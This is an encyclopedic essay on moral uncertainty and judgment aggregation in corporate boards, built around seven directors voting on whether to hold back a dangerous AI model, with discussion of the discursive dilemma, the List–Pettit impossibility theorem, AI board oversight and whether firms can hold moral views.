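# Moral uncertainty in corporate boards: whose ethical views govern a firm and how to combine them

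## A board's decision about a dangerous release, and the terms it needs

A corporate board consists of the directors who hold final authority over a company. Some of a board's decisions depend on ethics as well as facts, and its members may be unsure what is right or disagree about it. Research on moral uncertainty in corporate boards is about whose ethical views should govern the firm in such cases and how to combine several people's views into one decision. It draws on a branch of ethics about how a person should act when unsure which moral view is correct, and on the theory of how groups vote on connected questions.

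### Seven directors and three claims

Imagine a company that has trained a new AI model. The model would speed up medical research a great deal. It might also help an attacker build a weapon that could kill very many people. Seven directors must decide whether to hold the release, and their discussion comes down to three claims:

- **P:** Releasing the model exposes the public to a serious risk of catastrophe.
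- **Q:** No benefit can justify imposing such a risk on people without their consent.
- **R:** The company must hold the release.

Nobody has asked the public, so the board cannot claim its consent. Four of the directors, the *absolutist directors*, accept Q. They hold that nobody may impose a serious risk of catastrophe on people without their consent, whatever the benefits. The other three, the *balancing directors*, hold that a company may impose such a risk if the benefits are large enough.

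All three balancing directors think the benefits of this model are large enough. The absolutist directors do not dispute the size of the benefits but deny that it is relevant. No director objects to the model for any reason other than its risk. So if P is false, there is no reason to hold the release, and if Q is false, the benefits are enough to justify releasing the model. All seven directors therefore agree that R is true exactly when P and Q are both true. They vote as follows.

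| Directors | P: serious risk | Q: no benefit can justify it | R: hold the release | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absolutist |
| 3 and 4 | No | Yes | No | Absolutist |
| 5, 6 and 7 | Yes | No | No | Balancing |

Directors 3 and 4 have the same ethical views as directors 1 and 2 but vote the other way on the release because they think the danger is small. Directors 5, 6 and 7 think the danger is real but would release the model anyway. Each director's three answers are consistent with one another, but the board's totals may not be.

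### Doubt about facts, doubt about morality, and disagreement

P is an empirical claim about what the model can do, who might get hold of it, and how well the safeguards work. Its one evaluative word is "serious", and somebody has to decide how large a probability counts as serious. One way is to set a *risk threshold*, a probability of harm, fixed in advance, above which the company will not act. We assume the seven directors have already agreed on what "serious" means, which leaves P as a question of fact.

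Real directors make judgments of this kind. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) wrote that he sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The first claim is a judgment like P, but it does not commit him on Q. He could have written the same sentence whether or not he thinks a large enough benefit would justify a serious risk of catastrophe.

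The standard way to decide under uncertainty about facts is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure scores 100, relief 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, against 90 for A. The doctor should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs. Her uncertainty is factual rather than ethical, because she knows what she wants for the patient but not which drug would achieve it.

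A person facing *moral uncertainty*, by contrast, is unsure which moral view is correct and would remain unsure even if they knew all the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect people alive now and people in the future, but does not know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. Similarly, a director could know the precise probability of catastrophe and still not know whether Q is true.

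*Moral disagreement* means that different people hold different moral views, though each of them may be entirely confident. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, point out that moral uncertainty and moral disagreement have separate literatures, one on what an individual should do when she is morally unsure and one on what a government may do when reasonable citizens disagree.

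Boards easily confuse these three, since the minutes record each of them as "the directors had concerns". The difference between the last two is easiest to see with numbers. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Suppose that on one board four directors have credence 1 in Q and three have credence 0, while on another board all seven have credence 4/7, or about 0.57. The average credence is the same on both boards. If directors vote yes when they think Q is more likely true than false, the first board splits four to three, while the second accepts Q unanimously even though none of its members is close to certain of it.

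A good argument about Q might persuade everyone on the second board but nobody on the first, if the first board's members are as certain as their credences imply. Each director on the second board also has a reason to consider a halfway measure, such as releasing the model only to a few vetted medical laboratories, as insurance against being wrong about ethics. Nobody on the first board wants such insurance, so the measure could pass there only as a bargain between the two camps.

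Actual boards will usually be somewhere in between, and disagreement can itself produce doubt. A director who learns that three intelligent colleagues reject a principle she holds may become less sure of it. Barrett and Schmidt note that writers on moral uncertainty treat widespread disagreement as a key reason to be uncertain. How much her confidence should change is a hard question that MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave aside.

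### Weighing moral views in one person's head

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an individual director in moral doubt should treat that doubt much as the doctor treats her doubt about the drugs. They call the strength of the moral reasons in favour of an option its *choiceworthiness*. An option's *expected choiceworthiness* is its average choiceworthiness across moral views, with each view weighted by the director's credence in it. The director should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, they argue, at least where scores are comparable across views.

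Take one person, separate from the seven, who is certain that P is true. She has credence 0.7 in a balancing view, on which releasing the model would be a good thing, worth 10 more than holding it. She has credence 0.3 in a strict view, on which imposing the risk is a grave wrong, scored at −40. (This strict view is not yet an absolute one, since 40 is a finite number.)

| Option | Balancing view (credence 0.7) | Strict view (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
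|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −40 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should hold the release, although she thinks it more likely than not that releasing would be right. With these scores, she should hold whenever her credence in the strict view is above 0.2. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she would follow whichever view she finds most probable, and so release. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule ignores how much is at stake under each view. Going ahead looks reckless if an act is slightly better on one view but gravely wrong on another that is almost as probable.

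The same calculation can include doubt about the facts. Suppose her credence in P falls from 1 to 0.5, independently of her moral views, and both views score the release at +10 if there is no serious risk. The chance that she would be doing the grave wrong is now 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the expected choiceworthiness of releasing is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5. She should now release, even though her moral views have not changed. If her moral credences stay the same, she needs better evidence about the model before the vote, because she should not release if her credence in P rises above two-thirds.

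The weak point of the method is the −40 that the strict view assigns to the wrong. If that score were −20, the first sum would be 7 − 6 = +1, and she would release even when certain of the risk. The decision can therefore depend heavily on the exchange rate between two moral views, and it isn't obvious what would make one rate correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, think this problem can't be solved. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people do make such comparisons intelligibly in many cases, and that there are fallback methods for the rest. Hedden and others also deny that moral doubt affects what one ought to do at all. In their view, one ought to do what the true morality requires, whatever one believes. That may be so, but it doesn't help a director who has to vote without knowing which morality is true.

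An absolute prohibition causes a worse problem than an uncertain exchange rate. Under Q, *no* benefit can justify the risk. Suppose the director represents this with a very large penalty, say −1,000. At a credence of 0.3, that contributes −300 to the sum, so any benefit scored above about 430 on the balancing view will outweigh it, contrary to Q. The natural repair is to score the wrong as minus infinity. MacAskill and colleagues show the result with the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but gives 1% credence to the view that lying is always forbidden. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so maximising the sum would require Doug not to lie, even if his credence in that view were one in a billion.

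Doug should presumably also give some tiny credence to a view that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. Both of his options then score minus infinity, and the method cannot rank them. A director faces the same problem if she allows even a small chance that withholding a life-saving technology is absolutely wrong. She could avoid it by giving absolute views zero credence, but MacAskill and colleagues reject this as overconfident, since it implies that no argument or evidence could ever change her mind. Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same problem under factual uncertainty, so it is not special to ethics. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the director still has no number she can use to compare her options.

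The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that almost any act, including driving a friend to the airport, carries some chance of killing an innocent person. An absolutist who forbade every such chance would forbid nearly everything. This is why Q refers to a *serious* risk, but the absolutist must then explain why the line falls at, say, 0.1% and not at 0.2%. Some philosophers avoid drawing a line by capping the benefits instead. Suppose saving lives can never score more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person scores −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10%. The drawback is that saving a life then counts for less because one has already saved many others.

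These problems arise for people who partly believe in an absolute prohibition, and for any board that tries to combine the views of a convinced absolutist and a colleague who weighs competing considerations in one calculation. A director who is fully certain of Q avoids them because she has no moral doubt to average. Once she accepts P, she votes to hold.

### What boards, committees and executives each decide

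In most companies the shareholders elect the directors. The board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive, and it keeps certain large decisions for itself. The executives run the company day to day. For a product release, they commission the tests, write the account of the risks and usually propose what to do. A committee is a smaller group of directors who take on part of the board's work. Some committees only advise the full board, and others can make decisions themselves.

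OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was at first an advisory committee to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. OpenAI later turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel that can halt a release it finds unsafe. OpenAI has an unusual structure in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. That board also appoints and can remove the company's directors, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

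Staff still make most of the judgments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and the directors' committee may oversee them. Company leaders brief the committee on the test results. The directors' opinion of P therefore depends heavily on what executives and staff tell them, and part-time directors have few ways to check that information.

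The committee does use its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. More information can reduce doubt about P, but it doesn't help with Q, and OpenAI's rules don't settle Q either. Under the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors who decide on safety and security may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They therefore may not weigh investors' profits against the danger. But a balancing director can read "benefits all of humanity" as an instruction to weigh cures against risks, while an absolutist can read it as forbidding anyone to gamble with humanity's safety, both in good faith.

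### The order of the board's tasks

The board must first decide whose views count: the directors', the executives', or perhaps the firm's own, if a firm can have any. Barrett and Schmidt leave open the same question about whose beliefs a government should combine. The board must then choose how to vote, including whether to vote on P and Q or directly on R. A yes-or-no vote hides how sure each director is, so the board may next want to combine their degrees of confidence, which requires a rule for turning seven credences into one. It must also decide what to do about the directors who accept no trade-offs. No finite score can represent their view, and an infinite score would impose it on everyone else.

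## How consistent directors can produce an inconsistent board

Suppose the chair of the seven-director board puts P, Q and R to the vote one at a time, and the minutes record each majority decision.

| Claim | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: serious risk | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 | Passes 5 to 2 |
| Q: no benefit can justify it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | Passes 4 to 3 |
| R: hold the release | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails 5 to 2 |

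The board has accepted that releasing the model exposes the public to a serious risk of catastrophe, and that no benefit can justify such a risk. It has also refused to hold back the release. All seven directors agree that R is true exactly when P and Q are both true, so the board has contradicted itself. Yet each director was consistent, voted sincerely and kept the same views between votes.

The contradiction is possible because different people make up the two majorities. A director has reason to vote for R only if she accepts both P and Q. Five directors accept P and four accept Q, but only directors 1 and 2 accept both.

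### From courts to company boards

Modern interest in this problem began with courts. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) describes a criminal appeal before three judges. The defendant argues that the police coerced his confession and, separately, that jury selection was discriminatory. One judge accepts only the argument about the confession, another accepts only the argument about the jury, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore think the trial was unfair and would reverse the conviction. But if the court votes on each argument separately, each one fails by two to one and the conviction stands. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result unfair to the defendant, but they also saw a point in voting on each argument separately, because it helps a court treat coerced confessions the same way from case to case.

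Kornhauser and Sager's better-known example, from *The Many as One* (2004), has the same structure as the seven-director case. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both claims, one accepts only that there was a valid contract, and one accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. A majority accepts each claim, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox* because legal doctrine connects the two claims to the verdict. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Vacca had already published a similar example in 1921.

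Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) showed that the problem doesn't depend on courts or legal doctrine. In his example, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the risk is above some tolerable threshold and the safety measure would bring it below that threshold.

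| Worker | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Pettit renamed the problem the *discursive dilemma*. He chose "discursive" because the problem can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a choice between two unattractive options rather than a paradox in the strict sense. The workers can follow the majority on the pay, against the reasons they have collectively accepted, or follow those reasons to a decision that most of them reject.

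A group can also be inconsistent when its members agree unanimously on the decision. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) add a third condition to the workers' decision, that they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against giving up the pay, but each condition passes by two to one. Similarly, a board could vote unanimously to release a model even though each reason for holding it back had majority support.

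This structure is harmless in some group decisions. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Two of them want to go to the bistro, one for the food and the other because it is close. A majority would agree that they should choose based on the food, and a different majority would agree that the rival restaurant has better food. Together, these judgments favor the rival, but the friends should still go to the bistro, because the vote is meant to satisfy their preferences and each person has the final say about what she prefers.

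If Q were a preference of this kind, the board's contradiction would be equally harmless. But the absolutist and balancing directors each think the other side is wrong about Q. Kornhauser and Sager treat such disputes as disagreements in judgment. They add that even someone who thinks basic moral values are arbitrary can accept that there are right and wrong answers about what follows from them. So a sceptic about ethics would still have to admit that the board has made a mistake somewhere.

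### The impossibility theorem

One might suspect that the fault lies with simple majority voting and that a cleverer rule would avoid it. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules has the same fault. They ask for a rule that takes each member's judgments and returns judgments for the group, and they set four conditions on it:

- **Any consistent individual views.** The rule must work whatever the directors think, as long as each director's own views are complete and consistent. List and Pettit call this *universal domain*.
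- **Complete and consistent group views.** For every claim, the board must accept either the claim or its denial and never both. It must also accept whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.
- **Equal members.** If two directors swapped all their opinions, the board's views would stay the same. This is *anonymity*.
- **The same rule for every claim.** The board's view of a claim must depend only on which directors accept that claim. If exactly the same directors accept two claims, the board must accept both or neither. This is *systematicity*.

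List and Pettit show that no rule meets all four conditions when a group of two or more people judges two independent claims and their conjunction. In the board's case, R serves as the conjunction because it is true exactly when P and Q are both true.

One set of votes is enough to prove the result for a board of seven. In this set, which differs from the votes in the seven-director case, three directors accept both P and Q, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q, and two accept neither.

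| Number of directors | P | Q | R | Not-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total in favour** | **4** | **4** | **3** | **4** |

1. Because all members count equally, only the number of directors who accept a claim can matter, and not who they are.
2. Because the same rule applies to every claim, two claims with the same number of supporters must get the same result.
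3. P, Q and not-R each have four supporters, so the board must accept all three or reject all three.
4. Suppose it accepts all three. P and Q together imply R, so the board must accept R as well as not-R, which is inconsistent.
5. Suppose it rejects all three. Having rejected not-R, the board must accept R to be complete. But R implies P, which it has rejected. This is inconsistent too.

The proof does not depend on majority voting. The board would accept all three claims under majority voting and reject all three if a claim needed five votes to pass. Both rules fail, as would any other rule that met the remaining conditions.

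The votes in the seven-director case would not have been enough for the proof. There P and not-R have five supporters each but Q has four, so a rule may treat Q differently. A bizarre rule could accept claims with five supporters, reject those with four, and accept those with three. Under that rule the board would accept P, reject Q and release the model, which is consistent. But the rule fails on the votes in the proof, and the first condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of votes.

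Changing the size of the board doesn't help. A board with an even number of directors can split equally between R and not-R, and a rule that treats both claims alike must then accept both or neither.

### What a board has to give up

List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most controversial of their conditions, and later work examined how much the result depends on it. List reports a 2006 theorem by Pauly and van Hees that kept systematicity but dropped the condition that members count equally. The only rules left were dictatorships, under which the group always adopts the views of one fixed member. In 2007, Dietrich and List extended the result to a much wider range of connected claims. The rules left were dictatorships and "inverse dictatorships", under which the group always believes the opposite of what one member does.

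Systematicity has two parts. One part, *independence*, requires the board to decide each claim only on the votes about that claim. The other requires the same standard for all claims. Suppose a board keeps independence but may use different standards for different claims, and must adopt any set of views that all its members share. Dietrich and List, and separately Dokow and Holzman, proved that only dictatorships remain if the claims are connected closely enough, which requires two things. First, a chain of implications, with the help of other claims on the agenda, must be able to lead from any claim to any other. Second, there must be a set of claims that are inconsistent only when taken all together, and that become consistent if one denies some even number of them.

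The claims before the seven directors meet the requirement about denials, because P, Q and not-R are inconsistent together, but not-R is consistent with the denials of P and Q. They don't meet the requirement about chains of implications. We can infer the denial of R from the denial of P, but no chain of implications leads from the denial of R to the truth of P. The theorem therefore allows the board to avoid inconsistency by accepting P, Q or R only if all seven directors accept it, and otherwise accepting its denial. Under this rule, the board can never accept P and Q without also accepting R.

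If a board has seven directors whose votes count equally, only a unanimity rule ensures that it accepts whatever follows from the claims it passes. If six votes were enough, one group of six could pass P and a different group of six could pass Q. The board would then have to accept R, which follows from P and Q together, even if only the five directors in both groups voted for it. Since R also implies P and Q, five votes would have to be enough for those claims too. Repeating the argument reduces the number of votes needed to three and then to zero.

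Requiring unanimity is a bad solution for a board that is deciding about a catastrophe. In the seven-director case no claim has unanimous support, so the board would record that there is no serious risk, although five directors think there is. The board also can't reverse the presumption and let one worried director pass a claim. If one director accepted only P, another only Q and the rest neither, the board would accept both reasons for holding the release and reject R, which nobody accepts.

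List and Pettit set out more practical ways to escape their theorem, each of which gives up one of the conditions.

| Condition given up | What the board might do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent individual views | Rely on discussion to bring views closer together | It has no answer when discussion fails |
| Equal members | Let the chair's judgments settle the matter | The other directors' votes may count for nothing |
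| The same rule for every claim | Vote on P and Q and accept what follows | It may take a decision that most directors oppose |
| Completeness | Accept only claims with more than two-thirds support | It may have no view on a claim it needs to settle |

In the seven-director case, a threshold of more than two-thirds requires five votes. P and not-R both reach it, but neither Q nor its denial does. The board therefore releases the model, admits that the risk is serious and takes no position on whether benefits can justify such a risk. These positions are consistent with each other, but P and not-R together imply that Q is false, which only three of the seven directors believe. To avoid endorsing that minority view, the board must refuse to draw an obvious inference from its own decisions.

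If the board must draw such inferences, its choice of rules is again severely restricted. List reports that, for sufficiently connected claims, the independent rules that respect unanimity are then *oligarchies*, under which the group accepts only what every member of some fixed set accepts. If all directors count equally, that set is the whole board, so a single dissenter can prevent the board from having a view.

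List and Pettit also mention letting the board hold inconsistent views or ignore what its views imply. They dismiss both options because such judgments could hardly guide anyone's actions.

### When the contradiction cannot arise

Many boards will never face this problem because their members' views happen to follow a pattern that prevents it. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting produces consistent judgments when the members' views show *unidimensional alignment*. This means the members can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The order may reflect how cautious they are or their politics, or it may have no particular meaning.

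Suppose that, before the company has tested the model, directors 1 and 2 accept both P and Q, directors 3 and 4 accept only Q, and directors 5, 6 and 7 accept neither because they think the danger is small. If the directors line up from 1 to 7, the supporters of each claim now stand to the left of everyone else. Because the number of directors is odd, a claim has a majority exactly when the person in the middle, director 4, accepts it. The board therefore has the same views as director 4, and since those are consistent, the board's are too. It accepts Q, rejects P and releases the model.

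Now suppose staff present test results that persuade directors 5, 6 and 7 that the danger is serious. These three still want to release the model, because they think its benefits are large enough to justify the risk. Nobody else changes her mind. The votes are now the same as in the seven-director case, so a board that was consistent before the three directors learned of the danger now contradicts itself.

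No other order would restore the alignment. Only directors 3 and 4 reject P, so they would have to stand together at one end of the line. Only directors 5, 6 and 7 reject Q, so they would also need an end. Only directors 1 and 2 accept R, so they would need an end too, but a line has only two.

Alignment prevents the contradiction, but a board can also avoid it without alignment. If director 3 gave up Q in the seven-director case, Q would fail by four to three. The board would then consistently accept the risk and release the model, although its members still could not be arranged on a line.

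List's review also describes a more general condition, *value restriction*. Applied to this board, it means that majority voting cannot produce the contradiction if at least one of three camps is missing: directors who accept both P and Q, those who accept Q but vote to release, and those who accept P but vote to release. The seven-director case has all three camps.

How often real boards have all three camps is an empirical question. People who are strict about imposing risks may also tend to think the risks are large, in which case many boards will be roughly aligned. But P is about what a model can do and Q is about ethics, so a board that recruits some members for technical knowledge and others for independent moral judgment gives up some of the uniformity that would protect it from inconsistency.

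### Reasons for regulators, courts and successors

A board could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on R and leaving P and Q to each director's conscience. List illustrates the appeal of this approach in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* with a legislature that agrees unanimously to protect a natural habitat, although some members care about its beauty, others about its religious significance and others about tourism. If the members had to vote on an official reason, they might reject every one.

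Five of the seven directors vote to release the model, two because they think the danger is small and three because they think the benefits justify it. The board can truthfully tell a regulator that it decided to release the model, but it can't give a reason that most of its members accept.

That may be tolerable for a park, but when a product could kill very many people, the regulator needs to know which explanation reflects the board's reasoning. If the board thinks the danger is small, the regulator can examine the tests. If it thinks the benefits are large enough to justify the danger, the regulator can ask who receives them and who bears the risk. Some boards also cannot keep their reasons private. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general restrict the considerations its directors may use in safety decisions, and nobody can check whether the directors have complied without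 knowing which considerations they used.

Silence in one meeting wouldn't be enough, because boards make connected decisions over months and years. Suppose the seven directors adopt a safety policy containing Q in March, accept a risk report containing P in June, and vote to release the model in September. Each vote follows the majority and none looks strange on its own, but a court deciding whether the directors had followed the company's policy would find all three in the minutes. List and Pettit give a similar example of a political party that promises tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere.

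Pettit argues that a group which lets its decisions drift from its stated reasons in this way is not "conversable". He means that outsiders cannot take what the group says at face value and use it to criticise what the group later does. In his view this matters most for people subject to the group's power, because they can contest its decisions only if it will answer for its reasons. He would hold the group, rather than its individual members, to those reasons, partly because the group continues when members leave.

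Kornhauser and Sager object that the dilemma does not show that reasons should take priority over outcomes. When a group's votes on the two conflict, it cannot follow both, and anyone who prefers to follow the reasons must defend that preference separately. They had also argued in *Unpacking the Court* that a divided court can still treat like cases alike. If each judge sticks to her own view, the court will decide the same case the same way every time, even if its rulings together fit no judge's theory of the law. Similarly, if the same model came before the seven directors again, they would still vote five to two to release it. A regulator who knew the directors' views could predict their decisions.

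Logic alone doesn't favour following the reasons, because the board could become consistent by giving up its vote on any one of P, Q or R. Being able to predict the board is of limited use, because the regulator must know how each director thinks about both questions, and the prediction fails when the directors change.

Suppose director 7 retires and her successor reads the minutes to find out how the board will treat the next dangerous model. The recorded reasons imply that the board should hold it, but the recorded decision suggests releasing it. She can ask her colleagues to withdraw one of the three votes, but they would have to choose which. Withdrawing P would mean admitting that the board had misjudged the danger, while withdrawing Q would mean accepting that it was now willing to impose a serious risk of catastrophe on the public for a large enough benefit.

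## Whether a firm can hold moral views of its own and answer for them

Director 7's successor cannot tell from the minutes alone whether the firm believes that a large enough benefit can justify a serious risk of catastrophe. On one view, only people have beliefs, so "the firm believes Q" is shorthand for some fact about its directors, and the firm has no belief of its own for her to find. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that some organised groups really are *group agents*, which form and act on beliefs and aims that we can attribute to the group itself. If they are right, a firm can hold a moral view that most of its directors reject, and the public can blame the firm itself for acting on it.

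### How a firm can believe what most of its directors deny

List and Pettit's argument begins with what it takes to be an agent at all.

1. An agent has to keep its views consistent as it adopts new ones, because it cannot act on views that contradict one another.
2. Majority votes on connected claims cannot guarantee consistency, and the impossibility theorem extends the problem to many other rules.
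3. A group that reliably stays consistent must therefore overrule some of its own majorities.
4. When it does so, it holds a view that most of its members reject.
5. The group's view of a claim therefore depends on what its members think about all the connected claims taken together, and not only on what they think about that one.

Suppose the seven directors, embarrassed by their contradiction, agree to vote only on P and Q and to accept whatever conclusion follows. This is called a *premise-based procedure*. P passes by five to two and Q by four to three, so the firm accepts R and holds the release, even though only directors 1 and 2 think it should.

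Now suppose director 3 gives up Q but changes none of her other views. She still opposes holding the release because she thinks the danger is small. A vote on R would split the same way as before, with two in favour and five against. But Q now fails by four to three, so the firm releases the model. The firm has reversed its view of R although no director has. Its view of R therefore depends on what its directors think about P and Q.

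List and Pettit accept that a group's views cannot change unless something changes among its members. They still speak of "groups with minds of their own" because they think outsiders have little chance of predicting a group agent, or of arguing with it and putting pressure on it, if they consider only its members one by one.

### Whether the members explain everything

The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander and the accounting scholar Julia Morley think this last claim goes too far. In *Accounting for groups* (2021), they point out that "little chance" could mean that tracing a group's behaviour to its members takes more time and information than we usually have, which is true but hardly makes the group irreducible. It could also mean that nobody could trace it even in principle, but they argue that the theorem doesn't show this.

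The seven-director case supports them. Under the premise-based procedure, the firm's view of R does not depend on the directors' votes on R, which is supposed to show that a group has its own mind. Yet the directors' votes on P and Q, together with the rule they adopted, fully explain the firm's decision.

Alexander and Morley also test the theorem's conditions against a real board, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts that over a hundred countries have adopted. Alexander and Morley draw on interviews with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, and find that it broke all four conditions.

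Two people chose all fourteen of the board's first members, looking for mostly like-minded colleagues, so the board never faced the full range of possible opinions. It was also inconsistent, withdrawing a proposed standard whose definition of a liability conflicted with its own official framework but leaving a very similar definition in force in another standard. Some members had more influence than others because they dominated discussion by force of personality or wrote text for the staff who were supposed to draft proposals independently.

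List and Pettit's argument depends most on the condition that a group should decide each claim by the same rule, based on its members' views of that claim. The board's predecessor broke this condition in the 1990s. It had three years to produce a set of core standards, or the international body of stock exchange regulators would not endorse any of its standards. To save time, it copied most of an American standard on financial instruments and passed it with little discussion of the details. Its members may have had strong opinions about those details, but they voted to keep the organisation relevant. As Alexander and Morley say, we can understand this perfectly well by looking at what individual members wanted and feared.

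The study covers only one board, and its interviewees recommended one another, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. But one case is enough to show that a group can break the condition without becoming mysterious, so the burden of proof falls on those who say that irreducible group agents are widespread.

The study also suggests that some boards will rarely face the problem behind List and Pettit's argument. The seven directors contradict themselves only because they form three camps, whereas the accounting board's members split into two.

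Alexander and Morley allow that a group may deserve to be called an agent just as much when we can trace its behaviour to its members. Their dispute with List and Pettit is therefore mostly about explanation. A board can accept Alexander and Morley's criticism in full and still hold that the firm has a view. The firm in our example accepts R in the sense that matters to a regulator: the board adopted R by an agreed procedure, R follows from reasons the board has recorded, and staff will act on it.

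### Whether a group agent has to be consistent

The economist Robert Sugden asks a more basic question in the title of his review of the book, *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012). He notes that combining judgments is central to List and Pettit's account of group agency. Their argument depends on the premise that a group must keep its judgments consistent to be an agent. The accounting board looks like a counterexample, since it went on issuing rules while its definitions conflicted.

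A related doubt comes from the work of Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer. List and Pettit treat a group's reasoning as something to design, whereas these writers give more weight to habits and rules of thumb that have worked in a particular environment. Alexander and Morley report Gigerenzer's argument that individuals make many decisions without conscious deliberation. If rules of thumb can also work well for groups, a board might do better with rough customs than with a logically consistent procedure.

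This is plausible for decisions that a company makes often, because it can see which customs work and drop the rest. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe, because the board would learn of its mistake only after the harm was done. The inconsistency also matters more in that case. Two definitions of a liability can sit in separate documents for years, but P, Q and not-R all bear on the same model in the same week. Whether or not the firm releases the model, it will contradict something it has told the public. So the consistency requirement seems too strong as a test of whether a firm is an agent, but reasonable for a firm that asks other people to trust its judgment about their safety.

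### What would make a firm morally uncertain

The model discussed so far uses yes-or-no judgments. A firm may accept Q, reject it or take no position, but the model cannot represent a firm that is 60% confident of Q. What follows therefore extrapolates from List and Pettit's approach beyond what they have established.

A vote of four to three for Q does not make the firm 57% confident of Q, since all seven directors may be certain and the firm may treat Q as settled once it passes. A firm also isn't morally uncertain merely because it has no position on Q. It may never have considered the question, just as a person who has never heard of a theory is not uncertain about it. If the directors averaged their credences, the result would describe the firm's confidence only if it affected what the firm did.

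If we attribute beliefs to a firm because of how it reasons and acts, we should attribute doubt to it on the same grounds. We can look for evidence of that doubt in at least four places.

| Evidence | What it might show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | Which moral aims outlast the present directors | Broad wording can suit both camps |
| Published reasons | Whether the firm presents Q as settled or open | Admitting doubt costs little |
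| Spending on hedges | How much the firm will give up in case it is wrong | A bargain or a fear of lawsuits can look the same |
| Conditions for changing course | Whether moral arguments can alter the decision | The firm may ignore its own conditions |

Hedging is the only one of these that yields numbers. In the earlier example, releasing the model scores +10 on a balancing view and −40 on a strict (but not absolute) one. Suppose the firm could also release it only to vetted laboratories, and that this scores +6 on the balancing view, because fewer researchers benefit, and −5 on the strict view, because some risk remains. The firm's credence in the strict view is *c*.

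- **Full release:** 10(1 − *c*) − 40*c* = 10 − 50*c*
- **Restricted release:** 6(1 − *c*) − 5*c* = 6 − 11*c*
- **Hold:** 0

The restricted release beats the full release if *c* is above 4/39, or about 0.10, and beats holding if *c* is below 6/11, or about 0.55. So if the firm chooses the restricted release and maximises expected choiceworthiness with these scores, its credence in the strict view is between about 0.10 and 0.55. This range is wide, and different scores would move both ends of it. We can't infer from the firm's choice which scores it uses.

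More importantly, people who have no moral doubt could make the same choice. Absolutist and balancing directors might settle on the restricted release as a truce, or the company's lawyers might insist on it. We can distinguish these explanations by asking what would make the firm change course. A truce lasts until one camp gains a seat, and a legal precaution lasts until the law changes. If the firm is morally uncertain, a good argument about Q should be able to change its decision even if the directors and the law stay the same.

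The conditions for changing course are therefore the best of the four kinds of evidence, provided they are part of the firm's procedures. Suppose the board adopts a policy of reviewing Q every year with outside critics and widening or narrowing the release based on its conclusions. If it follows this policy for several years, through several changes of director, it is reasonable to say that the firm is unsure about Q. If only director 4 has doubts, they are hers rather than the firm's, and no one on the board will hold them after she leaves.

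### What it takes for a firm to answer for its acts

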